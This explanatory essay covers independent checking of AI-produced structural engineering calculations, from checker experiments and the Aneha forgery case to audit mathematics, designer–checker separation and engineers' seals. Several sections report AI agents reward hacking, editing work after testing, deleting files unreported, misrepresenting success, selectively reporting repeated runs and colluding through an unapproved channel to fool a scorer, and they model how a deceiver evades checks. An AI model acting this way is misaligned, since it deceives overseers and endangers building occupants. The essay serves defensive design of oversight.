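The experiment was exploratory, and its comparison was uneven. Fable and Astra never did the tasks as single agents, so the only baselines are their chances of writing three correct programs without running any code, 79.4% for Fable and 68.8% for Astra. Some of the improvement must come from being able to run a program and fix it. The Astra–Fable pair cost $65.72 for its 85 runs, while Opus 5 cost $38.54 working alone in SimpleAgent. A single agent with the larger budget might do as well, and Hamdi and colleagues suggest testing this at equal cost.

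A more basic limit for building design is that the specification already defined the physical model. In the task on vibrating solids, for example, it stated which points could not move. Neither agent had to judge from a four-bolt connection whether the end of a beam could rotate.

### Letting a fixed program decide

The structural design system that Luo and colleagues described in August 2026 relies on three layers of checks rather than the language model's judgment. One tests the solver on ten standard cases, such as a simple beam and a two-storey frame. Results must be within 1% of the textbook formula for simple beams and cantilevers, and within 2% or 3% of a separate model in ANSYS, an established commercial program, for continuous beams and frames. Another layer automatically checks each structural model and produces a picture of it. The third checks the design against the design code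 and returns violations to the language model for repair.

Luo and colleagues tried the system on 44 designs of five types. With the repairs switched off, 56.8% of runs met the code, whether one agent had all the tools or five agents divided the work. With the repairs on, 98.6% of 440 runs met it. All six failures were on frames that needed a different layout, because the system could change only the sizes of members. It reported each of these as non-compliant and left the decision to the engineer, which the testers in the other experiment never did.

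The 98.6% success rate measures how often the system could satisfy its own checker, because the program that counted the successes had also guided the repairs. ANSYS confirmed the solver on standard cases but did not recompute each design. The picture of the model gives the user the best chance of noticing a wrong support, but scripts gave the user's answers during the experiments, so nobody measured how often a person would notice. The repairs also lowered the average minimum safety factor from 10.4 to 6.7, which is still ample but leaves less margin if a support is misread.

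A fixed program can also check the model against the specification, which addresses the beam's problem more directly. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) studies input files that language models wrote for MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform. Its checker reads each file without running the simulation, reconstructs the equations and boundary conditions the file describes, and compares them with the ones requested. Only 14–27% of cases both ran and satisfied every check. If the checker cannot reconstruct part of the model, it reports that part as unresolved and does not accept it.

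Checks on the numbers alone can miss an error in the model. Engineers often refine the mesh to see whether the answer converges, but the answer from a wrong model converges too. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) includes a case in which one boundary is electrically insulated when it should be grounded according to the specification. The answer converges as the mesh gets finer and is only 0.2% off, which is within any reasonable tolerance, but a check against the specification rejects it. In the same paper, seven solvers written by language models ran, and mesh refinement did not distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

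With other dimensions or loads, the same wrong boundary could cause an error much larger than 0.2%. Similarly, treating a beam's ends as "built in" is harmless if the joints are stiff and bolted but disastrous if the beam is on fin plates.

Comparing outputs is still necessary, because a correct model does not guarantee a correct answer. *OceanCoder* (2026) reports on 100 AI-written programs for ocean engineering. People had judged 48 of them valid and 52 invalid. A checker that examined the inputs as well as the execution agreed with the people on 94, and examining the outputs settled the other six. But a plain comparison of outputs also rejected 13 valid programs. Ten differed from the reference only in their labels, and two gave a direction as 0° where the reference had 360° or the reverse. A firm that writes its own comparison program should expect a few weeks of such false alarms before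 its warnings become useful.

### Rejecting more without judging better

A simple measure of a checker's judgement is the share of bad results it catches minus the share of good results it rejects. A checker that rejects everything scores zero. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that when language models reviewed longer stretches of work at once, they rejected more of both the good and the bad, and became no better at telling them apart.

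Asking a reviewer for more detail can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five older models, including GPT-4o, judge whether short programs met a written requirement. The models rejected many more correct programs when they also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a much smaller problem. The difference was due partly to the models and partly to errors in the answer key. The released test code for one set of programs defined its checks but never ran them, so nobody had confirmed that the programs labelled correct were correct. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first clean-up, and some of the AI reviewers' supposed false alarms turned out to be right.

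With the labels corrected, the reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs and missed 1.0% of faulty ones when asked only for a verdict. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 5.9% and missed 0.8%. The measure of judgement is therefore 95.3 points for the bare verdict and 93.3 for the detailed review. If the same rates applied to 10,000 beams of which 1% were wrong, the detailed review would reject 584 good beams, compared with 366 for the bare verdict, and catch at most one more bad one.

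This arithmetic leaves out the value of the explanations. When the reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed its tests 93.1% of the time. Engineers can also resolve an alarm much faster if it identifies a particular bolt than if it gives only a verdict. A firm could probably get most of both benefits by asking for verdicts first, then requesting explanations only for the beams that are rejected.

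False alarms also differ far more between models than misses do. Farrag cites a 2026 test by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed computer chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A firm that compared AI checkers only by the errors they catch would see little difference between them, and could choose one that rejects about half of the correct designs it reviews.

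### What the checker is allowed to answer

A checker can notice a flaw and still accept the calculation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version in each pair could be solved, and the other contained a value or an assumption that made it impossible. The models had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve", without being warned that a problem might be flawed.

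Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they were given. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would probably have noticed the correction, but software that reads only the status would have missed it. In five replies, the correction appeared only in the running text. For the floor beam, an AI checker might note that a fin plate cannot hold the ends fixed, calculate a moment of 441 kNm for pinned ends, and return "solved" to a program that then releases the original drawing.

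When Yang and Wang replaced the answer option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12, and the older Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9. But Opus 4.8 solved fewer of the valid problems, 19 instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 dropped from 29 to 25. A test using only flawed problems would have missed these declines.

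As in the experiment with tests, a model's skill at solving problems did not determine how well it checked. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

### Drawings, documents and missing loads

Construction drawings are harder for a language model to check than program code, because much of what matters is in the lines rather than the text. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 196 review tasks using real construction documents, many of which contained errors inserted by experts. In one task, the agents had to find labels that did not match the part of the drawing they pointed to. They scored 100% when the text alone revealed the error, but 5% when they had to follow a line from the label to the part. Most runs began by extracting the text from the file, which discards the layout.

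The agents did little better at reviewing submittals, the documents in which a contractor proposes particular products for approval. The best score was 23.1 out of 100, largely because the agents reported too many problems that did not exist. These scores are surely out of date, since they come from March 2026 and from models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which newer ones have overtaken. Most of the researchers work for Nomic, whose document tools were part of the test. Still, the difficulty the scores measure is the same one that determines whether an agent checks the 10 m beam correctly. An agent that reads "450 mm deep, four M20 bolts" from the text may miss that the flanges stop short of the column.

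Omissions are hard to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. The experiment did not test engineering calculations or count false alarms. Still, a calculation that leaves out a ceiling load looks just like one for a floor with no ceiling, unless the checker has added up the loads from the drawings.

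Going back to the source also made the difference in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where a model checked short AI-written financial summaries for a single wrong figure. When it could look up only one line of the companies' accounts, it caught a third of the errors. The same model caught them all with nine lookups. A firm that limits how many drawings its checker can open may therefore be limiting its detection rate without realising it.

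An AI checker needs a source clear enough to check against. *Buildrix* (2026), a trial of AI agents on eight building engineering tasks, found that a clear, structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75, a bigger gain than any change of model produced. Most of the good results for AI checking come from work with a precise written specification, and a real client's brief is seldom that precise. Before an AI can check the floor beam properly, someone may have to write down what the floor must carry and how its joints should behave.

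### Setting up a check on the beam

The failures suggest that a firm could keep the checking agent away from the designing agent's files and have it first use the specification to write down what it expects: a load of 35.25 kN/m, ends that can rotate, and a moment of 441 kNm at mid-span. The coder–tester arrangement had expected values drawn from the specification, which were missing when agents made the same mistake in both the program and its test.

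When the designer revises the beam, every earlier test runs again, because a heavier section, for example, would fix the strength but might no longer fit the joint. If a test has to be removed, a person should approve the removal and keep the reason on file. Hamdi and colleagues let their tester remove tests freely, which is convenient, but an agent under pressure to finish could remove a test to hide a disagreement.

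Approval should apply to one exact version of the drawings, the model and the calculation. A program can store a hash of each file with the approval. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If somebody later removes a bolt from the fin plate, the new hashes won't match the stored ones, and the approval lapses. This takes almost no extra work, and it would have stopped the agents that edited their programs after the last test.

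The agent also needs a third answer besides "pass" and "fail". If it cannot tell from the drawings whether the joint lets the beam rotate, it should report that and refer the question to an engineer. The firm can track how often this happens, since a checker that never uses the third answer in a thousand beams is probably guessing on some of them.

To test whether these checks work, the firm can use paired problems like Yang and Wang's. It draws the same beam twice, once with joints that stop the ends from rotating and once with fin plates, which don't, and submits both drawings with a calculation that assumes built-in ends. A good checker passes the first and rejects the second. The firm should repeat the test every few weeks, even if nobody has changed anything, because a checker's results can shift. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems in three runs. In another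 run, started about a day later with the same prompts and the same reported model, it rejected 12.

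## Calculations meant to deceive

Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect with a small firm near Tokyo, calculated how much reinforcing steel apartment blocks and hotels needed to survive earthquakes. In November 2005 he admitted falsifying the figures. By the following March, investigators had found 98 forgeries among the 205 buildings he had worked on. Local governments or licensed private agencies had approved all 98, although they had legal powers, the full documents and about seven years to notice. The case is probably the best human precedent for an AI that shapes a calculation to pass a check.

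### How the forgeries passed

The land ministry's emergency committee, in its *報告書* (*Report*, 2006), traced the forgeries to about 1998. It concluded that Aneha had altered or fabricated calculation sheets because he could not meet both his clients' cost limits and the building code. The committee does not describe individual pages. The buildings' steel bars were too thin and too few, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*, and Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Japanese buildings fraudulently designed* (2006) put the concrete frames at 30 to 70% of what the rules required.

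A calculation can be false without containing a visible mistake. If someone enters too small a load, a sound program will process it correctly, and every later page will be consistent with it.

The calculation for a ten-storey building ran to 200 or 300 pages, and an official at one agency told The Japan Times Weekly that checking all of it was impossible (*Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*, 2005). The committee found that examiners had also come to assume that anything printed by a ministry-certified commercial structural program met the code. They seldom looked at the model behind the output. But certification covered only the program, not the numbers typed into it or what happened to the printed pages afterwards.

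Aneha said that an ordinary check would have stopped him. eHomes, one of the agencies that approved his work, called the falsification skilful. Both had an interest in blaming someone else, but 29 local governments and six agencies let forgeries through, including a few by other designers, which suggests that the fault lay in ordinary practice. Commercial pressure explains only part of this. Applicants could choose their agency, and agencies competed on speed, but The Japan Times reported that local governments, which had less reason to please developers, missed 41 of the 98 forgeries.

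The architects who hired Aneha did not check his work, and inspectors who visited the buildings during construction found no structural safety problems. Some builders had doubts about the drawings but said nothing. At least one buyer paid a licensed architect to check the structure of an apartment block, and that architect also missed the forgery. The committee remarks that hardly anyone at the time would have suspected forgery.

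Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1298* describes a British case in which an engineer passed off another firm's calculations as their own for a high-risk building, after changing the font and the firm's name on every page. The original name survived in one image, which revealed the copying. The copied calculations did not properly account for the new building's requirements, so a checker who recalculated from its drawings could have found the problem without seeing the name.

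### How it came to light

Accounts of the discovery differ. The Los Angeles Times credits an internal audit at eHomes, while Canadian Consulting Engineer reports that a worried contractor asked another engineer to check one of Aneha's designs. A timeline in a Korean magazine for structural engineers may reconcile them. According to 정 (2005), *일본 구조계산서 위조 사건의 충격*, eHomes started its audit on 20 October 2005 after receiving outside information, and Aneha's forgery was confirmed at a meeting on 25 October. The president of eHomes e-mailed the ministry the next day, and the ministry went public on 17 November.

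Another agency, Nihon ERI, had received an earlier warning in about April 2004, in the form of information casting doubt on a set of structural calculations. It treated the matter as an error in a single application and did not pass it on to the authorities. That would have been a reasonable response to an honest mistake, but the designer was a forger, so one false calculation was a reason to suspect all the others.

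Aneha told parliament that a contractor, Kimura Construction, had pressed him to use less steel. KHL's *Architect faked results* (2008) reports that the company admitted pressing him on costs but said it had trusted him as the expert. *耐震偽装と建築士法等の改正* (Makino [牧野], 2010) recounts that investigators concluded he had forged the calculations alone from the start. His apartment blocks were cheap and had few columns and walls in the way, which then brought him more work. He did not need any of the checkers to collude with him.

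### What Japan changed, and at what cost

Amended laws that took effect in June 2007 added a second judgement of the structural calculations for certain buildings, on top of the ordinary examination. They also created a separate qualification for structural designers and tightened inspections. NILIM reports that the ministry replaced its certification of calculation programs with a new system intended to prevent falsification. The committee had also noticed that vendors kept correcting their programs after certification under the old system, so the version in use was often not the one the ministry had approved. The periodic recalculation of sample buildings began alongside these changes.

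The second judgement is meant to test the designer's judgement against that of someone equally able. Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry* calls it a peer review of the submitted documents, which would make it closer to review than to independent recomputation. It has given designers more questions to answer. Fifteen years after the second judgement was introduced, the national conference of building officials (日本建築行政会議) noted in *構造計算適合性判定における指摘事項の事例等について* that many applications still needed further explanation. Most of the queries concerned the designer's assumptions and figures, or parts of a design that the programs could not represent. The Japanese surveys had found most of the errors in these same areas, so the second judges seem to be looking in the right place. It is not known how many forgeries they have stopped or deterred.

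Falsification meanwhile came to light in other parts of the industry. NILIM lists fraudulent specimens in fire tests (2007), altered data for the rubber bearings that isolate buildings from earthquakes (2015), misused construction records for foundation piles (2015) and altered inspection data for dampers (2018). These cases do not show that forgers moved on because structural calculations had become harder to fake. A recalculation takes the stiffness of a bearing from the manufacturer's data, so if that figure is false, the original calculation and the recalculation will both be wrong.

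The reform slowed construction at first. According to Tokyo Reporter, approvals that had typically taken 21 days took 70. Housing starts in September 2007 were 44% lower than a year earlier, and the government gave the housing slump as one reason for cutting its growth forecast from 2.1% to 1.3%. The minister blamed unfamiliarity with the new process, and by December the fall had narrowed to 19%. A year into the reform, the structural engineers' association JSCA complained in *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008) that the ministry had rushed the new technical standards and that some examiners were demanding calculations the law did not require. A firm that responds to one deceptive AI by checking everything more slowly can expect similar complaints.

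### How a deceiver differs from a blunderer

Suppose that a firm has measured how often its check misses four kinds of error in beam calculations. The figures here are invented.

| Error | Share of honest mistakes | Chance that the check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | 40% | 5% |
| Forgotten safety factors | 30% | 1% |
| Missing ceiling load | 20% | 20% |
| False support | 10% | 60% |

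For a designer who makes honest mistakes, the miss rate is the average weighted by the second column:

0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 12.3%.

A deceptive designer who knows the table will always use a false support and succeed 60% of the time. Improving the check on dimensions until it misses nothing would lower the average miss rate to 10.3% but leave the deceiver's success rate unchanged. Reducing the miss rate for false supports from 60% to 20% would lower the average to 8.3% and cut the deceiver's success rate by two-thirds. A firm worried about deception should therefore work on the type of error its checks miss most often, even if honest designers rarely make it.

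If the firm adds an engineer who looks only at the joints and misses 10% of false supports, these pass both checks only 6% of the time, provided that the two checks miss different cases. The deceiver's best chance is now the missing ceiling, at 20%. But leaving out the ceiling hides only 4% of the beam's moment, while the false support hides a third of it, so the deceiver has lost a great deal either way. The size of the lie that can get through matters as much as the chance of its getting through. (The same is true of quantities shaded within a tolerance.)

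The 60% figure may be too low. If the check misses the same 60% of beams every time, perhaps because their joints are hard to read on the drawings, a deceiver who recognises those beams will always succeed.

A false modelling assumption can go undetected in a second calculation, and it is easier to excuse than false arithmetic. The committee reports that some of the buildings the authorities had found too weak passed when engineers modelled them differently or used another permitted method of calculation. Competent engineers disagree about such things, so a designer caught with a convenient assumption can call it a judgement, which is not a possible defence for a fabricated page. Aneha could rely on cruder forgeries because almost nobody was recomputing his work.

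A deceiver may also find a checker who cooperates. Let k be the chance of this, and let N be the chance that an honest checker misses the error. Then

P(miss) = k + (1 − k) × N.

With k = 0.2 and N = 0.1, the false result passes 28% of the time. Here k depends on what the two parties want, so it can rise when they stand to gain from agreeing. A developer that gives its next job to whichever agency was quickest raises k, even if nobody discusses a forgery.

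### Comparing results with a deceiver

CG 300, the British standard for highway structures, lets the designer and the checker consult each other about their results. When both are honest, this is a sensible way to save time, because a phone call can clear up a mistake about a beam's supports.

If the designer is deceptive, the same call can lead the checker to drop a correct objection. The designer might say that the fabricator always stiffens these joints, and a checker who is short of time and can't disprove this might accept it. If the checker finds the error 90% of the time but drops the objection in half of those cases, the check catches only 45% of errors. The designer also learns from the call which assumptions the checker has examined, and can infer which ones nobody has.

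The permission therefore fails the test as it stands. Recording both results before the call would preserve the checker's objection but would not stop the checker from dropping it, so the checker should change a recorded answer only because of a document, never because of an explanation. If the designer says that the fabricator will stiffen the joint, someone should draw the stiffened joint, and the checker should check it. Either the designer withdraws a false claim, or the drawing changes and the beam gets a joint that can hold its ends. Either way the building is safe, and the checker does not have to decide whether the designer was lying.

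This would not stop a checker who is colluding with the designer, since the two can record matching false answers in advance. To guard against collusion, a firm needs a third party, chosen by neither of them, who sometimes repeats the check.

### How often AI systems cheat or overstate

AI developers and outside testers have found many cases of AI systems passing a test without doing the work it was meant to measure, which is usually called reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash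 had the highest, 62.8%.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Each variant of a scenario ran only five times, so the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the scores differ much too widely across models to be due to chance, so the choice of model matters. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

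In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat, with rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often failed to admit it when questioned. Asking an AI whether its calculation is honest is therefore a poor check, though it takes so little effort that a firm might as well do it.

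Cheating also occurs in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A firm can rule out that lie by accepting approvals only directly from the checker. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. The list includes only bad cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

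The research group Epoch AI found a milder fault that may be harder to catch. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Fable 5 and Sol, had to invent a better way of training AI. Neither came close to the human method used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

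Structural engineers who simulate earthquakes face the same problem, because the result depends on which recorded ground motion they use. Suppose that a weak frame passes in 1 run out of 10. If an AI tries ten ground motions, the chance that at least one run passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

An AI that reports only the passing run has not written any false numbers, so a checker who repeats that run will confirm the result. A checker who picks a different ground motion will reject the frame nine times out of ten. The firm can also keep an automatic log of every run, outside the AI's control, and compare the number of runs logged with the number reported.

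In Gray Swan's scenarios, agents took shortcuts to complete a task, and in Epoch AI's experiment, they made weak results look strong. Neither measured deliberate sabotage of engineering work. An AI that falsified a calculation to make a beam fail might never cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates are evidence that an AI's own account of its work can be misleading, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI would falsify a beam calculation on purpose.

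### What random audits can find

A firm that cannot recompute every calculation may recompute a random sample. If m of N calculations are false and the firm recomputes n of them, each one it picks has a chance of 1 − m/N of being sound. The chance that the audit includes at least one false calculation is then about

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

The formula is approximate because it ignores that an auditor will not pick the same calculation twice. It also assumes that recomputation exposes every false calculation it covers. If recomputation exposes only a share s of them, m/N becomes s × m/N.

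Random audits work very well against habitual forgers. Nearly half of Aneha's calculations were false. Recomputing five of the 205 at random would have had a 96% chance of including a forgery. Even a national audit that covered 1 building in 100, with no suspicion of anyone in particular, would have had a good chance over the years:

1 − 0.99⁹⁸ = 63%.

An audit is much less likely to catch a single false calculation. If one of 1,000 calculations is false and the firm recomputes 50 at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the false one. To raise that chance to 95%, the firm would have to recompute 950.

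| False calculations in 1,000 | Found by auditing 50 | Found by auditing 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 8 | 33% | 94% |
| 50 | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The middle row corresponds to Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, though nobody has shown that this rate applies to beam calculations. An audit would soon expose an AI that cheats habitually. Because copies of a model tend to behave alike, finding one instance of cheating would cast doubt on everything the model had produced.

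Small audits can still deter people because they have a lot to lose. If a forgery brings a gain G, and discovery has a probability p and costs the forger L, forging is a bad bet whenever

p × L > G.

If a forged calculation earns an architect one fee and discovery ends a career worth 200 fees, auditing 1 building in 100 makes the expected loss from forgery two fees, twice the gain. Aneha lost his licence and was sentenced to five years in prison, but for seven years his chance of being caught had been close to zero.

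An AI may have nothing that corresponds to L, since it has no licence, savings or liberty to lose. Its developer can withdraw or retrain it, but whether that prospect would influence a deceptive AI depends on the AI's aims, which a firm cannot learn from its calculations. Unlike Aneha, a deceiver with a single critical falsehood to hide needs to succeed only once. At p = 5% it has a 95% chance of success, and punishing it afterwards would not undo a building's collapse.

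The committee mentions a proposal for using audits more cleverly against human forgers. Designers who confessed by a deadline would be treated more leniently, and those caught in a later sample more harshly, much as competition authorities treat members of a cartel. The part that could carry over to AI is offering an easier option than forgery. Aneha forged calculations when no design could meet both the cost limit and the code. An agent that has to find a lighter beam should be able to report that none exists, and the firm should count this as a completed task.

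### Recomputing everything critical

A random audit is likely to miss a single critical falsehood, so the firm has to recompute every calculation in which an error could kill people. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 calculations are critical and the firm has time to check 100. If it chooses all 100 at random, each calculation has a 10% chance of being checked. If it instead recomputes all 60 critical calculations and 40 of the other 940 at random, it covers every critical one and still has about a 4% chance of checking each of the others. The firm should keep the random checks, because a deceiver that knew the other 940 were never checked could falsify them without risk of an audit catching it.

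The AI that produced the design must not influence which parts count as critical. At Sleipner, the analysis software selected the places for hand checks and missed the wall that failed, though no deception was involved. An engineer can list the critical parts from the drawings, starting with columns that hold up many floors, joints with no alternative path for the load, and parts that nobody will be able to inspect later. Repetition can also make a part critical. A single floor beam would not belong on the list, but the 10 m beam does if it appears 200 times in a building, because one false calculation then affects all 200.

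Even if the firm recomputes everything on the list, a check that misses 60% of false supports will still miss most of them on the critical beams. The firm should therefore use its best check on those beams, which starts from the drawings. Where the AI can supply a witness that proves the result, the firm should ask for one.

### Fixing the design before revealing the checks

If an AI knows in advance which 50 of its 1,000 calculations the firm will recompute, it can put its falsehood among the other 950, and the chance of finding it drops from 5% to zero. The firm should therefore store a fixed copy of the whole design before drawing the sample, and draw it using random numbers that the AI could not have predicted. Drawing the sample after delivery takes no more work than drawing it before.

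Revisions can undo the benefit. Suppose that a check catches a certain kind of falsehood 90% of the time, and that a rejected design simply goes back to the AI for another attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, five attempts give

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The system that returns every violation to the AI for repair is very useful for fixing honest errors, but dangerous if the AI is trying to deceive, because the same feedback helps it learn what the check detects. One solution is to keep a final set of checks whose results the AI never sees. Another is to limit the number of attempts and have an engineer investigate each rejection before allowing the next attempt.

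When a calculation is found to be deliberately false, investigators should also check related work. After Japan's ministry recognized Aneha's falsifications, it had local authorities examine 786 buildings, including all of his and others by builders and developers connected with his projects. The checks were still unfinished after more than four months, at the end of March 2006, partly because some authorities had thrown away the applications. A firm that uses AI should keep the inputs, drawings and model version for every calculation, so that it can recheck all of a model's work within days.

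### Keeping designer and checker apart

The possibility of deception strengthens the case for separating agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads between agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

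Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents could not see any teammates' work, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

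These agents were doing tasks themselves, so the experiments don't show how often a checker would approve a cheat after seeing one. They do give a firm a reason to keep rejected calculations away from its other designing agents, as well as the designer's work away from the checker. A shared folder of past designs, though sensible in a human office, could spread a false assumption about fin plates through the design of a whole building.

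AI agents that are meant to work separately may still find ways to communicate. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unapproved channel, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. A firm that relies on two agents being unable to communicate should have someone other than the agents test this regularly, and should keep records of everything the agents send or store.

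For the critical beams, the safest arrangement is probably to include at least one check that involves no language model, such as an engineer with the joint drawings and a short fixed program. A designing AI cannot collude with a program that only compares numbers. It could still try to persuade the engineer, but if the engineer accepts only drawings and documents, the AI has to draw a joint that works.

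## Signatures and legal liability

An engineer who accepts only drawings and documents from an AI still has to sign the design. The signature records who will answer for the design if it fails, and that this person was qualified to judge it. It also gives the signer a reason to check, because they can lose their licence, savings or career over a bad design. The AI that designed the 10 m beam can't lose any of these, so the signature protects the public only through the checks the signer makes before signing.

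### Seals and certificates

In the United States, state boards license engineers, and a licensed engineer marks finished drawings with a seal showing their name and licence number. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) explains this as direct control and supervision of the work, full professional knowledge of it, and the authority to change or reject it throughout its development. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), adds that the engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions made. For the beam, someone might ask why its ends count as built in. If the engineer can answer only that the software assumed it, they were probably not in responsible charge.

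British highway authorities have the designers and checkers of a structure sign a certificate. In Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate*, which follows the national standard CG 300, the leaders of the design team and the check team certify that they used "reasonable professional skill and care" in trying to ensure that the structure follows the agreed basis of design and that the drawings show it accurately. They also list every drawing by number. A principal of the design firm, usually a director, signs as well, which commits the firm. For the two simplest categories of structure, one person may sign as both team leaders. The council's consultant then reviews the submission and its structures manager accepts the certificate, but neither takes over responsibility from the people who certified the work.

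The signers promise that they took care, but they don't guarantee a correct result. Two teams that had carefully agreed to treat the beam's ends as built in could both sign honestly, even if that assumption was wrong. The list of drawings is more useful when an AI is doing the design. If an agent changes a joint after the check, the new drawing will not match the list, provided that the drawing numbers include the revision.

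A seal can also end up on work that its owner has never seen. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* reports on an engineer in the US Virgin Islands who let another man use his seal on land surveys. The engineer had no surveyor's licence, took no part in the work and never visited the sites. The template for every survey included a computer-generated copy of the seal, with his name misspelt. The man who used it told the board that "everyone does it". In a State of Oklahoma case, an engineer who had left the firm in 2023 complained about plans that carried his seal but were not his work. Neither case involved AI, but a firm that lets software stamp each finished drawing would repeat the Virgin Islands arrangement much faster.

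Penalties vary widely. Aneha went to prison for his forgeries. In February 2026, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) fined an engineer $1,000, plus $1,557.95 in costs, for sealing materially deficient fire alarm designs for a condominium. The board also barred him from fire alarm work until he passed a specialist examination, and it will review his projects six and 18 months after that. The ban is probably a stronger deterrent than such a small fine.

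### What licensing bodies require when an engineer uses AI

Most bodies that have addressed AI have applied their existing rules to it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised in 2024 that AI software is a tool and that its laws do not directly ban it. In Canada, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) starts by supporting "responsible, transparent, and confident use".

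NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January with a letter pointing out that it is not Idaho law (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). NCEES wants licensed professionals to perform "independent checks" on an AI's output before using it, and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions, but it does not define an independent check. An engineer could run the AI's model of the beam through a second program, get 294 kNm again and believe they had done one.

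North Carolina's board is more specific and requires its licensees to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They may give an AI only data that they have verified, and they must keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how they validated the results. The rule doesn't require engineers to actually reproduce the output, so one who could work out 441 kNm in one line may never do so. But it does stop an engineer from sealing an analysis that nobody in the firm could carry out with conventional tools, however good the AI's record is, and this effect will grow.

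The rules will probably stay uneven for some time. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, tells investigators to expect inconsistent guidance. Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced bills on AI in 2025, and 38 states together adopted around 100 measures. Cornett suggests that investigators ask whether the engineer used AI, and also whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepts full responsibility for the output. She suggests that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence, and learn from that before using it for anything that needs a seal. These are her own views, not NCEES policy.

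In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) suggests that a senior engineer review any design an AI produces. It also points out that many countries' laws require "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks firms whether they meet this requirement when an AI does the work, but it doesn't answer the question. The safest reading of this requirement is that the competent person must be a human who understands the design well enough to have produced it, which is close to North Carolina's rule.

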